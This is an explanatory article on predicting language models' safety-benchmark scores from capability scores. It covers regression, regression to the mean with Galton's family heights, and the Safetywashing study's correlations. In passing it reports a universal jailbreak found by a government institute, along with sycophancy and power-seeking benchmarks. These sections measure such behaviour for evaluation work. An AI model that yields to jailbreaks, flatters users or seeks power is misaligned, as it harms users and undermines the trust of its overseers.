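# Predicting an AI model's safety from its capability when the two are imperfectly correlated

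## Forecasting a safety score from a capability score

Developers and outside researchers test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for both capability and safety. Capability tests measure how well a model does tasks such as writing code or solving math problems, while safety tests measure how often it does something harmful, dishonest or insecure. Capability results are plentiful and often appear the day a model comes out. Safety results are scarce and tend to come later, so people guess at a model's safety from its capability. The standard statistical tool for this is linear regression, which predicts one quantity from another with a straight line. The accuracy of the guess depends mostly on the correlation between capability and safety, a measure of how closely they vary together.

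Forecasting is typically needed when a new model has a capability score but no safety score. A company choosing a supplier, or a regulator deciding what to examine first, might want to predict the missing score. To do so, they need a panel, which is a set of earlier models that have both scores. *Safetywashing* (2024), for example, used a panel of common chat models.

### The two scores, and why one comes late

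A capability score summarises how well a model does tasks, usually by combining several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or exercises. One widely used score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to the *Overview* by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the institute estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it publishes a 90% interval with each score. A model needs only four usable benchmark results to get a score. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* already reported an Epoch score of 159, along with a score from another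 firm, Artificial Analysis, which had tested the model before its public release.

A safety score is a number from a test of harmful, dishonest or insecure behaviour. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, for example, averages six tests, including ones for how easily a model can be pressured into lying and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get round its safeguards. The index runs from 0 to 100 and lower is safer, so we reverse it by subtracting it from 100 before comparing it with capability. Claude Opus 4.5, the safest model on the index in late 2025, had a risk of 33.6, which becomes a safety score of 66.4. Reversing the scale changes the sign of a correlation but not its size. On the same dashboard, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in capability but ninth on risk.

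Safety reporting lags behind capability reporting for several reasons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, looked at which benchmark results developers had published for seven leading models. Almost all the developers reported the usual capability benchmarks. Most entries in the matching table for safety and related qualities were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. Stanford HAI does not take this as proof of neglect, since developers run many tests internally but rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks. Some qualities, such as fairness, also depend so much on the setting that a universal score is hard to construct.

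Safety tests can be harder to run, too. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a model that refuses a harmful request at first but complies after the user reframes it several times. A single-question test would miss this. Safeguards can also change right up to launch. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version.

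Even a long safety report may not provide usable scores. Google published 217 pages on the safety and security of Gemini 4 Argon, but the blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that there was often no way to tell what the scores meant. Public safety scores are becoming more available. Gray Swan (2026), a testing company, launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks in December 2026. For a new model, though, a forecast may be the only estimate available.

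### Averages, standard scores and correlation

The forecast uses a few basic statistics, illustrated here with a small invented panel. Suppose five models have capability scores of 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150, and safety scores, in the same order, of 55, 60, 50, 70 and 65. The average (or mean) is 140 for capability and 60 for safety.

The standard deviation, or SD, measures how far scores typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. Here the SD is about 7.1 for both scores. A standard score is the number of SDs a value lies above or below the average, so the model with a capability of 150, which is 10 above the average, has a standard score of 10 / 7.1, or about +1.4. Standard scores have no units, so a capability index can be compared with a safety test that uses a different scale.

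The correlation, r, is the average across models of the product of their two standard scores, as in Rafalab's *Regression*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. The product is positive if a model is above average on both scores or below average on both, and negative if it is above average on one and below on the other. For the five models the products are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average to 0.6. A correlation of 1 means that all the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 that they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 that there is no straight-line relationship.

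Many comparisons of AI models instead use the rank correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the two orderings. In the invented panel, ρ is also 0.6. If the highest safety score rose from 70 to 95, r would drop to 0.49, but ρ would stay at 0.6 because the order of the models would not change. Epoch AI prefers ranks when comparing benchmarks because scores level off as a benchmark becomes too easy, so the relationship between two benchmarks tends to be curved. The median rank correlation between its capability benchmarks is 0.73, and this agreement is Epoch's reason for reducing capability to one number. The formulas below require r, which is close to ρ when both scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) but may not be otherwise.

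### The prediction line

The forecast for a new model with the smallest average squared error is the conditional average, which is the average safety score of all models with the same capability score. A panel will have at most one model with exactly that score, so the regression line uses every model in the panel to estimate the conditional average at any point. In a Rafalab simulation with repeated samples of 50 pairs, the line gave much steadier forecasts than averaging the few cases near the value of interest.

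With capability as x and safety as y, the line is:

predicted y = mean of y + r × (SD of y / SD of x) × (x − mean of x)

In standard scores, this simplifies to a predicted safety score of r times the capability score. To see why, suppose the forecast is b times the capability score. Standard scores have an average square of 1, and the average product of the two scores is r, so the average squared error is 1 − 2br + b². This is smallest when b equals r, where it equals 1 − r². The square root of 1 − r² is the typical size of the forecast's error.

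The forecast is therefore always closer to the average than the score it came from, unless the correlation is perfect. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* gives an example from American college entrance tests. In his data, the correlation between mathematics and verbal scores is 0.835, so a student who scores 1.6 SDs above average in mathematics is forecast to score 0.835 × 1.6, or 1.34, SDs above average on the verbal test.

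### How far off the forecast can be

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score that the line predicts for it. The SD of the residuals, the residual spread, is:

residual spread = SD of y × √(1 − r²)

A larger invented panel also has r = 0.6. Capability has an average of 140 and an SD of 8, and safety has an average of 60 and an SD of 10. A new model scores 156 on capability, which is 2 SDs above average. Each extra point of capability raises the safety forecast by 0.6 × 10 / 8 = 0.75 points, so the forecast is 60 + 0.75 × 16 = 72, which is 1.2 SDs above average.

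The residual spread is 10 × √(1 − 0.36) = 8 points, or 0.8 of an SD. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 SDs of its centre, so the 95% range for the new model's safety score is roughly 56 to 88, or −0.4 to +2.8 in standard scores. The average safety score of 60 is 12 points below the forecast, or 1.5 times the residual spread. About 7% of a normal distribution lies further below its centre than that, so a model more capable than about 98% of its peers still has about a 7% chance of being less safe than average. Its chance of scoring at least +2 on safety, as it does on capability, is about 16%.

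This range is for a single model. The average safety score of a hundred new models that all scored 156 on capability would be very near 72 if the line were right, but that average is little help in deciding about one of them.

The spread shrinks slowly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation (r) | Variance explained (r²) | Residual spread, in SDs of safety | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
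| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.44 | 56% |

Research papers usually quote the figure in the second column, which makes a forecast sound better than it is. At r = 0.6, capability "explains 36% of the variance" in safety. Variance is an average of squared distances, so this means the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.64. On the original scale, the typical error falls from 1 to √0.64, or 0.8, so knowing the capability score reduces it by 20%. Halving the typical error would take a correlation of about 0.87. The two measures are easy to confuse. Rafalab, using a correlation of 0.5, first gives the share of variability explained as 13%, which is the fall in the SD, and then notes that in academic papers the phrase normally refers to the variance, which would make it 25%.

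Correlations between capability and safety can be much weaker than 0.6. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how prone models are to unsafe actions when they work as agents, reported a correlation of about 0.10 between safety (100 minus its risk score) and ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. At that correlation, a model 2 SDs above average in capability is forecast to be 0.2 SDs above average in safety, with about a 42% chance of being below average. The typical error is only 0.5% smaller than if the forecast ignored capability.

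### What the formulas assume

The regression line approximates the conditional average well only if the relationship is roughly straight. Rafalab illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four artificial data sets that all have a correlation of 0.82 but look very different when plotted. A straight line would be the wrong summary for some of them, so it helps to plot a panel before calculating anything.

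The 95% range and the 7% assume a straight-line relationship and residuals that are roughly normal, with the same spread at every level of capability. The last two assumptions can fail when many models score close to full marks on a safety test. If the average safety score in the invented panel were 85 instead of 60, the same arithmetic would give a range of 81 to 113 on a scale that stops at 100.

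For AI, the assumption most likely to fail is that the new model comes from the same population as the panel. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is nearly two SDs in the invented panel, which has an SD of 8, so a forecast for the newest model will often extend the line beyond the panel's capability scores. The correlation may also change. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a rank correlation between capability and one safety measure of about −0.45 for the first 21 models and −0.16 after 19 newer ones were added. Epoch AI also warns that, in its own benchmark comparisons, panels spanning many years of releases tend to produce higher correlations than panels covering a few months.

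Even with a stable population, r is only an estimate, usually from a small panel of AI models. Rafalab drew repeated samples of 25 pairs from a larger dataset, and the correlations averaged 0.43 with an SD of 0.16. By the textbook's approximate formula, an r of 0.6 from a panel of 25 models has a standard error of about 0.17. Changing r by one standard error in either direction would move the safety forecast for the model with a capability score of +2 to as low as +0.9 or as high as +1.5. This uncertainty is in addition to the residual spread.

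### Three separate questions

The forecast above estimates what safety score to expect from a model, given its capability. Two other problems are easy to confuse with that estimate, but they need different methods.

Predicting capability from safety requires its own regression line. Solving the line that predicts safety from capability backwards gives the wrong answer. With r = 0.6, a model 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in safety has a forecast capability 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 standard deviations above the mean. Solving the first line backwards would give 2.

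The other question is what would happen to a model's safety if its developer made it more capable. A regression line compares different models, which differ in much besides capability, including who built them and how much safety training they had. A confounder, meaning a third factor that influences both scores, can make them rise together even if raising one has no effect on the other. Answering this question takes an experiment, or at least a comparison that holds other factors fixed.

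## Heights of parents and children: regression to the mean and the two lines

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton found both regression lines in a single table of family heights. To study how closely children resemble their parents, he published the heights of 928 adults alongside those of their parents in 1886. Unusually tall parents had children who were, on average, closer to the mean height than they were. The parents of unusually tall children were also closer to the mean than their children, on average, and by a wider margin. Both results follow from an imperfect correlation, so they also apply to the scores of language models.

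### What Galton measured

Galton first noticed the effect in sweet peas. He sorted seeds into seven sizes and sent packets to friends around Britain, who planted them and sent back the crop. Each extra unit of diameter in the parent seeds was associated with only a third of a unit extra in their offspring. He then collected human evidence by offering prizes for family records, as he describes in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*.

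He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, and averaged each couple's heights into a figure he called the mid-parent. There were 205 mid-parents. The average height in the population was 68¼ inches.

Galton's table can be read in two directions. One starts from mid-parents of a given height and looks at their children, while the other starts from children of a given height and looks at their mid-parents. These are some of the medians (middle values), in inches:

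| Mid-parents' height | Median height of their children | Children's height | Median height of their mid-parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| 66.5 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| 68.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| 70.5 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| 72.5 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 70.0 |

The medians in the outermost rows are rough. The 72.2 in the bottom row, for instance, comes from only 19 children of six couples. But the second column clearly varies less than the first, and the fourth varies much less than the third.

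By Galton's figures, children deviate on average 2/3 as far from the population average as their mid-parents do, while mid-parents deviate on average only 1/3 as far as their children. So mid-parents 3 inches above average have children who average 2 inches above, but people 3 inches above average have mid-parents who average only 1 inch above.

The fractions are approximate because Galton smoothed his counts before estimating the fractions from them. Least-squares lines through all the medians in his table, weighted by the number of children each median is based on, have slopes of about 0.62 for predicting children's heights from mid-parents' heights and 0.28 for the reverse. J. Hamilton Dickson, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on the problem at Galton's request, calculated 6/17.6, or 0.34, for the second fraction.

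### Deriving the two lines

Let x be a mid-parent's standard score and y the child's. By the derivation in the previous section, the least-squares forecast of y is r times x. The derivation also works with x and y swapped, so the least-squares forecast of x is r times y.

On the same graph, with x running across and y running up, the second forecast, x = ry, is the line y = x/r. The line for predicting y has a slope of r, and the line for predicting x has a slope of 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, the slopes are 0.5 and 2. The lines coincide only when the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of zero they are at right angles, because the best forecast of either quantity is then its average.

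In the original units, the previous section's formula forecasts a child's deviation from the mean by multiplying the mid-parent's deviation by r × (SD of children / SD of mid-parents). The reverse forecast multiplies the child's deviation by r × (SD of mid-parents / SD of children). The product of the two factors is r², because the SDs cancel. Galton's fractions are 2/3 and 1/3, so r² = 2/9 and r is about 0.47.

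The two fractions differ only because mid-parents vary less than individuals. A tall father often has a wife of ordinary height, so averaging a couple's heights cancels some of the variation. If people marry without regard to height, the SD of mid-parents is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the SD of individuals. Galton checked this assumption and counted 32 marriages between a tall and a short person, against 27 between two tall or two short people. Dividing the correlation, 0.47, by 0.71 gives about 2/3, and multiplying it by 0.71 gives about 1/3. In standard scores, both forecasts shrink by the same factor, 0.47.

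When children are compared with a single parent, the spreads are equal, so the asymmetry disappears. Galton's later book, *Natural Inheritance*, puts the average deviation of sons at one-third of the parent's. Because the spreads are equal, that fraction is also the correlation.

### Vertical errors, horizontal errors and the principal axis

The difference between the lines is easiest to see on a scatter plot. If both quantities are roughly normal, the points form an oval cloud that tilts upwards. The prediction of y from a known x is the average y of the points in a thin vertical strip at that x. The errors are vertical distances, because x is known and only y is in doubt. The prediction of x from a known y is the average x of the points in a thin horizontal strip at that y, so the errors are horizontal distances.

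The vertical strips shrink to a point at the right-hand end of the oval, where its edge is vertical. The line for predicting y from x passes through that point. The line for predicting x from y passes through the oval's highest point, where the edge is horizontal. Neither line passes through the far tip of the oval, where its long axis ends.

The line through the tip of the cloud is the principal axis. It minimises the sum of the squared distances from the points, measured at right angles to the line, and runs in the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. In standard scores, the variance along a line at an angle θ to the horizontal is 1 + r × sin(2θ). For a positive correlation this is largest at 45 degrees, so the principal axis has a slope of 1, which lies between r and 1/r.

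Galton found the same arrangement by hand. When he connected the parts of his table with equal counts, he got concentric ellipses. With children's heights on the horizontal axis and mid-parents' heights on the vertical axis, the line for predicting mid-parents rises 1 inch for every 3 across, and the line for predicting children rises 3 for every 2. Dickson calculated that the ellipses' long axis lies between these lines, rising 1 for every 2.

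Unlike the regression forecasts, the principal axis depends on whether the heights are in inches or standard scores. In standard scores its slope is 1, which converts back to a rise of 0.71 inches for every inch across, whereas Dickson calculated a slope of 1/2 from the heights in inches.

The principal axis often looks like the natural line through the data, which can make a correct regression line look wrong. In *Straight Line Through Data*, the applied mathematician Trefethen recalls fitting a least-squares line to 1,000 points that were symmetric in x and y. He expected a slope of 45 degrees but got a much flatter one, and neither he nor the mathematician friends he consulted could see why. In his real application, relating people's weight to a power of their height, least squares gave an exponent of about 1.8 and the principal axis gave about 8.6.

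Which line to use depends on the purpose. The principal axis describes the shape of the cloud and treats both quantities alike, but it makes poor forecasts. In standard scores, a forecast with slope b has an average squared error of 1 − 2br + b², as given in the previous section. The principal axis has slope 1, so its error is 2 − 2r. At a correlation of 0.5 this equals 1, the same error as ignoring x and guessing the average every time.

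### Running a forecast backwards

Suppose the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is 0.5, and both have the same average and SD. We forecast that a father 2 SDs above average will have a son 1 SD above average. For a son 1 SD above average, we forecast a father 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 SDs, above average, rather than 2.

This is because fathers at +2 are rare. In a normal distribution, about 6.5 times as many fathers are near +0.5 as near +2. A father at +0.5 is about 0.69 times as likely as a father at +2 to have a son at +1. Since 6.5 × 0.69 is about 4.5, among the fathers of sons at +1, those near +0.5 outnumber those near +2 by about 4.5 to 1. Only about 4% of sons at +1 have a father at +2 or above.

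Galton anticipated the mistake of turning his 2/3 upside down. Someone who did so would expect a man's mid-parent to deviate 3/2 as much as the man himself, which is four and a half times the true figure of 1/3. Galton attributed the lower figure to how common average people are. Because there are so many of them, an exceptional man is more often the somewhat exceptional son of fairly ordinary parents than the average son of very exceptional ones.

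Predicting fathers' heights from sons' heights by solving the first line backwards means using a slope of 2 where the right slope is 0.5. By the same error formula, the average squared error is then 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, for a typical error of 1.73 SDs. The typical error is 0.87 SDs with the correct line and 1 SD when guessing the average for every father, so the backwards forecast is worse than ignoring the son's height. If capability and safety had a correlation of 0.5, using a table of safety forecasts backwards to infer a model's capability from its safety would also be worse than guessing the average capability.

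### Why the population does not shrink

Tall parents have less tall children and short parents have less short ones, yet each generation had about as many very tall and very short people as the last. Galton wondered why the first pattern didn't eventually make everyone the same height.

Regression applies to the average child of each kind of parent, while individual children scatter around that average. If fathers' heights have a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the forecasts for sons have a variance of 0.25. The scatter of sons around their forecasts has a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the two add up to 1, so sons vary exactly as much as their fathers did. Many of the unusually tall or short children have parents near the average height, because there are so many of these parents that even a small share of unusual children adds up to a lot of people.

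Galton's own measurements add up in the same way. He measured spread by the distance from the average within which half of the cases lie. That distance was 1.7 inches for the whole population and 1.5 inches for the children of similar mid-parents. For mid-parents it should be 1.7/√2, or about 1.2 inches, and two-thirds of that is 0.8. The squares of 0.8 and 1.5 add up to 2.89, which is 1.7 squared.

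Stephen Senn points out in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (2011) that without regression, heights in a population would have to spread out over the generations. If fathers' heights are scaled to a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the heights of sons whose fathers are equally tall have a variance of 0.75. If sons kept that scatter but averaged exactly their fathers' height, the variance across all sons would be 1.75. After ten generations it would be 8.5, and the standard deviation would have almost tripled.

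Regression also doesn't need anything to pull people towards the average. A pull that acted over time could explain why the children of unusually tall parents are closer to average height, on average, but not why the parents of unusually tall children are too. Galton's table shows both patterns. Regression can occur even when the average changes between generations. In one dataset from Brown University course slides, sons are an inch taller than their fathers on average. Yet fathers at least 72 inches tall averaged 72.8 inches, and their sons averaged only 71.5.

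Galton nevertheless explained regression by heredity. He thought that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more distant ancestors, who are so numerous that their average is close to that of the whole population. On this view, the ancestors' influence dilutes the parents' deviation by the same proportion however large it is, as water dilutes wine. He estimated that half of a child's deviation comes from the mid-parent, a quarter from the grandparents, and so on.

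This account can explain regression from parents to children but not from children to parents, since parents do not inherit from their children. Dickson also derived the ellipses after Galton had removed every mention of heredity from the problem. Heredity helps determine how large the correlation is, but whenever the correlation is below 1 and the spread is stable, regression follows, whatever the cause.

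### Secrist's mediocre businesses

In 1933 Horace Secrist, a professor at Northwestern University, published *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*. According to Wainer (2000), its more than 200 charts and tables purported to show that firms grow more mediocre over time. Firms with the highest earnings were only a little better than average ten years later, and poor performers had risen to only slightly below average. Secrist took this for an important economic phenomenon.

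The statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed the book the same year. His main objection, quoted in Friedman's *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (1992), was that Secrist had grouped the firms by their results in the first year and then followed each group's average. If Secrist had grouped them by their results in the last year, the same data would have shown the groups moving apart. Hotelling proposed testing whether the variance among individual firms had fallen.

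Hotelling (1934) set out the mathematics in a later letter. Suppose that the variance among firms stays the same from year to year, and that the correlation between a firm's results in successive years is r. If the firms are sorted into narrow groups by their first-year results, the variance among the group averages in the second year will be r² times what it was in the first. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls to 36%, so the groups appear to move 40% closer together even though the firms are as spread out as before.

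Hotelling accepted that a careful reader could find a correct claim in the book, but he thought the claim was trivial. He wrote that proving it with masses of business data was like proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns. A chart that grouped AI developers by last year's safety scores could produce the same appearance of convergence.

Economists have repeated the mistake since. Friedman's example is a 1989 book on productivity and a review of it, which both argued that rich countries were converging. Part of the evidence was that countries with low productivity in 1950 had grown faster up to 1979. When Friedman compared growth with productivity in 1979 instead, Japan and the United States still fitted the pattern, but the other countries showed essentially no relationship. The book also reported that the relative spread among individual countries had fallen,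 which is close to the test Hotelling had asked for, and Friedman did not conclude that the book was wrong. He credits Moses Abramovitz with the point that even this test can mislead, because the spread will fall without any real convergence if the measurements become more accurate over time.

### The flight instructors

People often notice regression and then invent a cause for it. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) describes a flight school where instructors adopted a policy of praising every well-executed manoeuvre, as psychologists recommended. The instructors later complained that trainees praised highly for a difficult manoeuvre usually did worse on the next one.

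The instructors did see trainees get worse after praise and better after shouting, but neither response need have caused the change. A very good manoeuvre usually owes something to luck as well as skill, and trainees improve slowly. If the correlation between successive attempts is 0.5, trainees who perform at +1.5 will average +0.75 on the next attempt, and those who perform at −1.5 will average −0.75, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who praises the first group and shouts at the second will therefore see decline after praise and improvement after shouting. Kahneman and Tversky thought that most people experience this pattern and are therefore rewarded for punishing others.

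Training in statistics did not help much. When Kahneman and Tversky put the instructors' problem to graduate students in psychology, none of them suggested regression. Some proposed that praise makes pilots overconfident, and others doubted that the instructors had seen any decline. Kahneman and Tversky also asked the students to give a range for the true IQ of a person who scored 140 on an IQ test subject to random error. Luck is more likely to have raised a score that high than lowered it, so the range should extend further below 140 than above it. Of 108 students, 73 gave a range centred on 140, and only 24 shifted it downward.

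### Retesting the worst models

The same thing happens when a developer picks its worst-scoring models, tries to fix them and tests them again. A safety score depends partly on luck, such as which questions are in the test and which of its possible answers a model gives. Reliability, the correlation between two measurements of the same thing by the same test, measures how much of the score is repeatable.

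In an invented example, a safety test has an average score of 60, an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.7. A developer chooses a model because it scored 40, which is 2 SDs below average. If nobody changes the model, its expected score on a retest with fresh questions is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 SDs below average, or 46. Its retest score would vary around 46 with an SD of 10 × √(1 − 0.49), or about 7 points, so the model has about an 80% chance of scoring above 40. A useless patch applied between the two tests would therefore probably look like a success. Likewise, the top scorer on the first test will probably score lower on the second.

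If the developer retested the model on the same questions instead of fresh ones, any bad luck in the choice of questions would carry over. The score would rise less and would still understate how well the model does on such questions in general.

Medical data show that the formula can be accurate. In a talk, the statistician Martin Bland (2004) used the pulse rates of 185 students, each measured by two observers. The first measurements averaged 72.6 beats per minute, and their correlation with the second was 0.675. Students whose first reading was above 90 averaged 100.2 on that reading, which is 27.6 above the overall average. The formula predicts that their second readings will average 72.6 + 0.675 × 27.6, or 91.2. They averaged 90.4.

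Senn simulated two blood pressure readings for each of 1,000 people, with no treatment in between and a correlation of just under 0.8. The overall distribution barely changed. But 285 people had high blood pressure at the first reading, and doctors who followed up only those people would have seen the group's average fall by more than 2 points and missed everyone whose pressure went from normal to high. Likewise, a developer who retests only the models that failed a safety test will miss any that passed the first time but would fail the second.

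### Separating a real improvement from regression

The usual solution is a comparison group chosen in the same way but left untreated. Both groups regress by the same amount on average, so the difference between them at the end estimates the effect of the treatment. Bland describes an Australian trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. Diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) fell by 12.2 points in patients who took the drug and by 6.6 in patients who took a placebo. The drug itself therefore lowered pressure by about 5.6 points, and more than half of the fall in the treated group would probably have occurred without it.

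In the placebo group, blood pressure also fell more in patients who started with higher readings. It fell by 5.0 points on average in those who started at 95 to 99, and by 9.2 in those who started at 105 to 109. If they had all been taking a real drug, researchers might have concluded that it worked best in the most serious cases. A safety patch that seems to help the worst models most needs to be checked against similar models that didn't receive it.

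Suppose a developer finds a group of models that all scored 40 on the invented safety test, patches a random half and leaves the rest alone. On retesting, the unpatched models average 46 and the patched ones 51. The patch raised the average by 5 points, but a developer who only compared the patched models' scores before and after would have attributed all 11 points of improvement to it.

Few developers have enough bad models for an experiment like that, but unlike doctors, they can keep the old version of a model and retest it alongside the patched one. If both versions answer the same fresh questions, the bad luck that led the developer to choose the model doesn't favor either version. Bland similarly recommends that medical researchers take two measurements at the start, using one to choose the patients and the other as the baseline.

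One retest of each version may still not be enough. At a reliability of 0.7, luck accounts for 30% of the variance in scores, which is an SD of about 5.5 points on this test. If the luck in the two results is independent, it gives the difference between them an SD of about 7.7 points, more than the 5-point improvement the developer is looking for. Averaging ten tests of each version, with new questions every time, would reduce that SD to about 2.4 points.

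## The 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks with general capability

The examples so far have mostly used invented correlations between capability and safety. *Safetywashing*, which Richard Ren and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, measured real ones for dozens of safety tests. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, suspected that many of these tests mainly measured capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which the team called safetywashing. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. People who audit benchmarks now routinely check whether safety tests are measuring capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks to see which ones rank models alike.

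The correlations below describe models far weaker than today's. Ren's main analysis used 26 chat models from 2023 and 2024 that anyone can download, including several versions of Meta's Llama and eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The team left out closed models mainly because it is hard to obtain the probabilities they give to each possible answer. It did score one closed model, GPT-4o, on ten of the capability benchmarks, and GPT-4o clearly outperformed all 26.

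### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

*Safetywashing* starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks. These include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The paper converts each column to standard scores, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out, and then combines the columns using principal component analysis.

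The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models when the squared weights add up to 1. It extends the principal axis of a scatter plot from two quantities to twelve. Benchmarks that correlate strongly with the others get larger weights. A model's capability score is its value on this sum. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, with an average of 0 and an SD of about 3.

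Each column has a variance of 1, so the table's total variance is 12. Among the chat models, the first component accounted for 70.8% of this, so a single number per model captures most of the variation between them but misses almost 30%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar figure for newer models, 79.4%, using twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard.

A plain average of the benchmarks would probably have given very similar results. adamk said so in reply to a reader's question about *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study posted on an online forum. *BenchScope* (2026) supports this with data from only one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where the first component had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of tasks solved.

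Finally, the team calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety test. They did the same with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

### Results from +0.82 to −0.88

These are some of the rank correlations for chat models:

| Test | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
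|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Picking the true answer to questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a language model acting as judge rates highly, in conversations of several turns | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that come inside jailbreak prompts collected from real users | −0.31 | −0.15 |
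| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user seems to prefer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Getting questions about hazardous biology wrong | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The paper reports these figures as percentages, so TruthfulQA's "capabilities correlation" of 81.2% is a rank correlation of 0.812, not a share of variance explained.

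For comparison, the team cites a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. That figure is a little too low for judging correlations with the capability score, because random errors partly cancel out in a combined score, so a single test tends to correlate better with the combination than with another single test. The twelve capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.83 with the capability score, which is a little too high because each benchmark is part of the score. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come very close to 0.83, while Chatbot Arena, the site where people vote on answers, is well below it at 0.62.

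ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it does. Ren's team thought this might explain why their correlations with capability have opposite signs, but warned against relying on the distinction without measuring each test's correlation.

The biology result also reflects knowledge, because a model loses points on WMDP by answering correctly and more capable models know more biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-2. GPT-5 is better at almost everything, but people may judge it less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it could help someone design a weapon.

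The team considers WMDP a good benchmark in one respect, because a developer can't raise the score just by making a model more capable. For forecasting, only the size of the correlation matters, not its sign. Of the seven tests in the table, capability predicts WMDP best.

### From rank correlations to forecasts

The forecasting formulas need r, but the study reports ρ. If capability and safety scores together follow a normal distribution, we can convert one into the other:

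r = 2 × sin(πρ/6)

The formula can be derived by comparing three models, A, B and C, drawn at random. A model's percentile is the chance that another random model scores below it. The rank correlation therefore depends on how often A beats B on capability and also beats C on safety. A's lead over B in capability and its lead over C in safety have only A in common, so the correlation between the two leads is r/2. For normal scores, the chance that both leads are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r/2)/(2π). Subtracting 1/4, the chance if the scores were unrelated, and dividing by 1/12, the variance of a percentile, gives ρ = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2). Solving for r gives the formula above. The two correlations, r and ρ, never differ by more than 0.02.

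Llama-3 70B Instruct had a capability score of 4.58, about 1.5 SDs above average. For a new model at +1.5, the forecasts in standard scores would be:

| Test | r | Forecast | Residual spread | 95% range | Chance of being less safe than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | +1.24 | 0.57 | +0.1 to +2.3 | 1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.33 | −0.49 | 0.94 | −2.3 to +1.4 | 70% |

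Predicting a model's safety score from its capability, rather than guessing the average score, reduces the typical error by about 43% for TruthfulQA but by less than 6% for jailbreaks.

Both forecasts are rough, partly because the capability scores in this panel are lopsided, with the weakest model 2.5 SDs below average and the strongest only 1.6 above. The panel is also small. A standard approximation for 26 independent models gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91 for the TruthfulQA rank correlation and −0.63 to +0.08 for the jailbreak one, so the sign of the second is uncertain. The real uncertainty is larger, because the eight Qwen models are hardly independent of one another. Desai and colleagues account for this by resampling whole families of models, instead of single models, when they calculate their intervals.

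### Why a correlation is not a slope

Two safety tests can have the same correlation with capability but regression lines with very different slopes. Suppose both correlations are 0.8, but scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points on the first test and 1 point on the second. For each extra SD of capability, the predicted score rises by 12 points on the first test, which would be worth advertising, but by only 0.8 points on the second, which would not.

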